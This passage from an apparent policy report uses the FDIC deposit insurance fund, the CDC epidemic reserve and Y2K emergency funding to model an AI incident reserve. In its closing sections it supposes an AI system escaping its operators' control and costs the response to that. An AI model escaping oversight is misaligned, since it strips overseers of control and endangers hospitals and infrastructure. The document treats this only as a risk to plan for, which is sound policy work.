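A government that depended on AI revenue might hesitate to restrict the industry. A $10 billion tax would create little dependence, since it is about 0.03% of American GDP. Sanders's payments would create much more, because a rule that halved the value of AI companies would eventually cut everyone's cheque by about $500 a year. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so voters can tolerate large changes, but they would know that a new safety rule had caused the $500 cut. Congress could reduce the pressure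 by saving part of the income in good years and by funding safety research from a separate tax that did not depend on share prices.

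## Emergency reserves: bank deposits, epidemics and Y2K

An emergency reserve is money that officials can spend without waiting for a legislature to vote. An emergency can require money within days, whereas a tax or levy brings it in over years. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, US health officials had no reserve for the first response and lost time finding money in another programme, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*.

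A reserve should go unused in most years, unlike a research laboratory's budget, which should be spent steadily. This makes it hard to tell whether a reserve is too large. The American fund that insures bank deposits has the most developed method for deciding how much to hold.

### A target based on past crises

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, protects its customers' deposits up to a standard limit of $250,000. Banks pay for this through premiums to the Deposit Insurance Fund. The FDIC measures the fund by its reserve ratio, the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures. The law requires a target of at least 1.35%, and the FDIC has chosen 2% every year since 2011 (Felton, *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*, 2025). In early 2026 the fund held $157.5 billion, or 1.43% of insured deposits (ABA Banking Journal, *Quarterly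 Banking Profile*, 2026). A ratio of 2% would have required about $220 billion.

The 2% comes from a simulation that FDIC (2010) describes. Analysts used the fund's recorded losses from 1950 to 2010 to calculate what its balance would have been each year under different premiums. They looked for a steady premium that would have kept the balance above zero through the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s and the one that began in 2008.

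For example, suppose a fund insures $1 trillion of deposits and collects $1 billion a year in premiums, ignoring interest and growth. A crisis costs it $6 billion, $9 billion and $8 billion in three successive years. Losses total $23 billion and premiums bring in $3 billion, so the fund needs $20 billion beforehand, or 2% of deposits. If it had stopped saving at 1.25%, it would run out in the second year and be $7.5 billion short by the end of the third. To avoid that, it would have to more than triple its premiums during the crisis, when banks could least afford them.

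The table shows the FDIC's results for the real fund. Premiums are in cents per $100 of deposits.

| Policy in good years | Steady premium needed | Ratio before the 1980s crisis | Ratio before the 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 7.44 | 2.48% | 2.03% |
| Return some of the money above 2% to banks | 8.45 | 2.24% | 1.98% |
| Cut premiums by a quarter above 2% and by half above 2.5% | 8.47 | 2.31% | 2.01% |
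| Return everything above 1.5% to banks | 21.96 | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| What happened | varied | 1.24% | 1.22% |

Capping the fund at 1.5% almost triples the premium, because the fund gives away money in good years that it will need later. The FDIC based its plan on cutting premiums. Under that policy, the fund needed 2.31% to cover the first crisis, so 2% would have fallen short. Felton calls 2% a minimum goal.

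Sixty years of records contain only two crises, so the target depends heavily on how bad those two happened to be. In the small example, a crisis twice as expensive would raise the necessary balance from $20 billion to $43 billion.

### The crises of 2008 and 2023

The FDIC's fund was too small in 2008 partly because of a law that some banks had supported. From 1996 to 2006, the FDIC could not charge healthy banks premiums once the fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits, and more than 90% of banks paid nothing. Bankers had been asking for lower premiums since 1936, two years after the FDIC opened.

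The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*. The fund still had cash, because the negative balance included a $44 billion deduction for failures that the FDIC expected but had not yet paid for. But cash was also falling, and in September 2009 the FDIC forecast that it would run short of cash in early 2010.

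The FDIC had already charged banks a special premium of $5.5 billion. It then made them pay just over three years of ordinary premiums in advance, which raised $45.7 billion in one day. Banks were holding unusually large amounts of cash, and because they could record the advance payment as an asset, it did not immediately reduce their profits. Even so, premiums for 2009 came to more than 140% of the industry's profits.

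Congress had also raised the FDIC's limit for borrowing from the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The FDIC did not borrow. A loan brings in cash but adds an equal debt, so it does not improve the fund's balance, and banks would eventually have had to pay the interest. The FDIC also thinks premiums should cover the losses it can predict, and it reserves the credit line for those it cannot. Even unused, the higher limit let the FDIC charge a smaller special premium.

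The next large losses came in 2023, when bank failures cost the fund $18.8 billion, up from an average of $172 million a year between 2016 and 2022. The reserve ratio fell from 1.25% to 1.11% in six months, according to regreport.info's *FDIC continues 2% target ratio for deposit insurance fund* (2024). The government used an emergency exception to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit, and the FDIC charged banks a special premium to recover the cost. Managers of any reserve should therefore expect pressure in a crisis to pay for more than the rules promise.

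### Whether the target is too high

The ratio had recovered to 1.50% by the third quarter of 2026 (Foster, 2026, *FDIC says insured banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter*). It has never reached 2%, but in June 2026 the FDIC proposed lower premiums for smaller banks, according to the Kansas City Fed.

Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026) argue in *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?* that the simulation behind the target needs updating because it used the losses the FDIC expected at the time. Both are economists at the American Bankers Association, and one used to run the FDIC division that recommends the target. The FDIC set aside $102.6 billion between early 2008 and early 2010, but the banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 cost it only about $69 billion. Regulators have also made banks hold more capital since then. Mitchell and Kleinpaste want the FDIC to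 run the simulation again with actual losses, but concede that these could understate the danger because they partly reflect the economy's recovery and the government's rescue decisions.

Their association's members would benefit from a lower target, but the suggestion is reasonable. Actual losses are the better guide if the fund only has to pay depositors, but if it also has to reassure the public during a crisis, it needs to cover the losses people fear at the time.

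### The epidemic reserve

After the delays over Zika, Congress set up the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The health secretary can release the money by declaring a public health emergency or deciding that one is likely, according to PolicyRisk's *Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund*. Officials can therefore act on a warning, whereas the World Bank's pandemic facility required deaths to reach set numbers before it released money.

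The law that created the reserve provided $50 million. Congress had put in $800 million by 2023, but $600 million of that came in 2020, after Covid-19 had begun to spread. Between fiscal 2020 and May 2023, the CDC spent $211 million from the reserve on Covid-19, Ebola and mpox, including diagnostic tests and airport screening. Health officials told GAO that having flexible money ready helped.

$211 million is tiny next to the trillions of dollars that Covid-19 cost the United States, but the reserve is meant to pay only for the first weeks of a response, while Congress decides on the rest. OpenOMB's *Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund*, a budget record, shows $601 million carried forward from one year to the next, which is harder to explain. Congress may have provided more than the CDC needed once larger emergency budgets arrived, or officials may have been saving the money for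 the next outbreak.

### The Y2K money

The Y2K problem had a known date. Many computers stored years as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900 and might fail or miscalculate when 2000 began. In 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money to repair federal systems, with $2.25 billion for civilian agencies and $1.1 billion for the Defense Department.

Agencies requested shares of the money from the White House budget office, which released it in batches. By May 1999 the office had allocated about $2.66 billion, or 79% of the total, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). It held back $13.65 million from the Energy Department because a House committee thought the planned use was not appropriate for emergency money.

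A flexible reserve suited the Y2K work because the cost was hard to predict, and an ordinary yearly budget would have been out of date before agencies could spend it. The estimate for the 24 largest agencies rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, with $1.2 billion of the increase coming in the last three months.

Agencies kept poor accounts of their Y2K spending. Only seven of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had tracked their actual costs for 1996 to 1998, and nine had not tracked them separately. By the budget office's figures, about $144 million of the emergency money went to Transportation and Treasury costs unrelated to Y2K. Agencies also postponed other computer projects, including security improvements. But many of them listed and ranked all their systems, which made later projects easier to manage.

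Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. This could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Settling the question would have required a comparison with similar systems that nobody repaired, because even better accounts would show only what agencies spent. An agency could have produced some of this evidence cheaply by copying an old system before repairing it, setting the copy's clock forward and recording what failed. An AI reserve could pay for a similar check, in which testers keep isolated, unrepaired copies of vulnerable systems and attack them after the real ones have been repaired.

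### What an AI incident reserve would buy

An AI incident reserve would pay for the first days of the response if an AI system escaped its operators' control or somebody used one in a large attack. It could pay for engineers to find and shut down the machines the system was using and replace stolen passwords, and for other teams to restore computer systems at hospitals and power companies from backups. If the attack had disabled telephone or internet networks, officials would need radios and satellite phones.

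Cash alone would not be enough, because everyone would want the same specialists and equipment in the same week. The government would have to sign contracts beforehand. Paying 500 specialists $50,000 a year each to be available at short notice would cost $25 million a year. Satellite phones would also have to be in the right buildings before the network failed.

Britain's £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will do some of this work. A reserve would add money for incidents too large for the unit to handle alone.

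The epidemic reserve's rule is a good model for releasing the money. A named official could release a first sum, say $100 million, after judging that a serious AI incident had begun or was likely. A larger sum could require a second opinion from the government's testing institute. The official would often depend on a developer for the first warning, so the law should require developers to report a loss of control within hours. A second official should have the same power to release money, in case the first is reluctant to admit that a policy has failed. A false alarm would waste some money, but a week's delay in a real emergency would do much more harm.

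### How large it should be

The FDIC's method would be hard to copy for AI. Its analysts had 60 years of data on losses and knew how many dollars of deposits the fund insured. AI has no record of catastrophes and no equivalent of insured deposits to limit the total loss. Records of ordinary cyberattacks would help estimate losses from small incidents, but they would be less useful for large ones, because AI agents might attack thousands of organisations at once, which human criminals rarely can.

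The reserve could still be a manageable size, because it would only have to pay for the response until the legislature could vote on more money, not for all the damage. Suppose that takes 60 days. With invented but plausible prices, 500 specialists at $3,000 a day would cost $90 million. Restoring the computers of 300 hospitals at $5 million each would cost another $1.5 billion, for a total of about $1.6 billion. If the attack hit 3,000 hospitals, the total would be about $15 billion. The cost of the specialists is easy to estimate, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the number of victims.

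The FDIC's division between premiums and borrowing would suit this problem. The reserve could hold $2 billion in cash for incidents that planners can reasonably foresee, with permission to borrow perhaps $20 billion from the Treasury for worse ones. A levy on developers could repay the loan afterwards, if they were still in business. The government would then not have to collect $20 billion in advance for a disaster that might never happen.

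The cash should be in place from the start, since three quarters of the epidemic reserve's money arrived after the pandemic had begun. It would also need replacing quickly, because a second AI attack could exploit the same weakness within days of the first. The FDIC, by comparison, normally has up to eight years to bring its fund back to the legal minimum. The law could let the Treasury refill the reserve automatically up to a fixed yearly limit and require a vote only beyond that.
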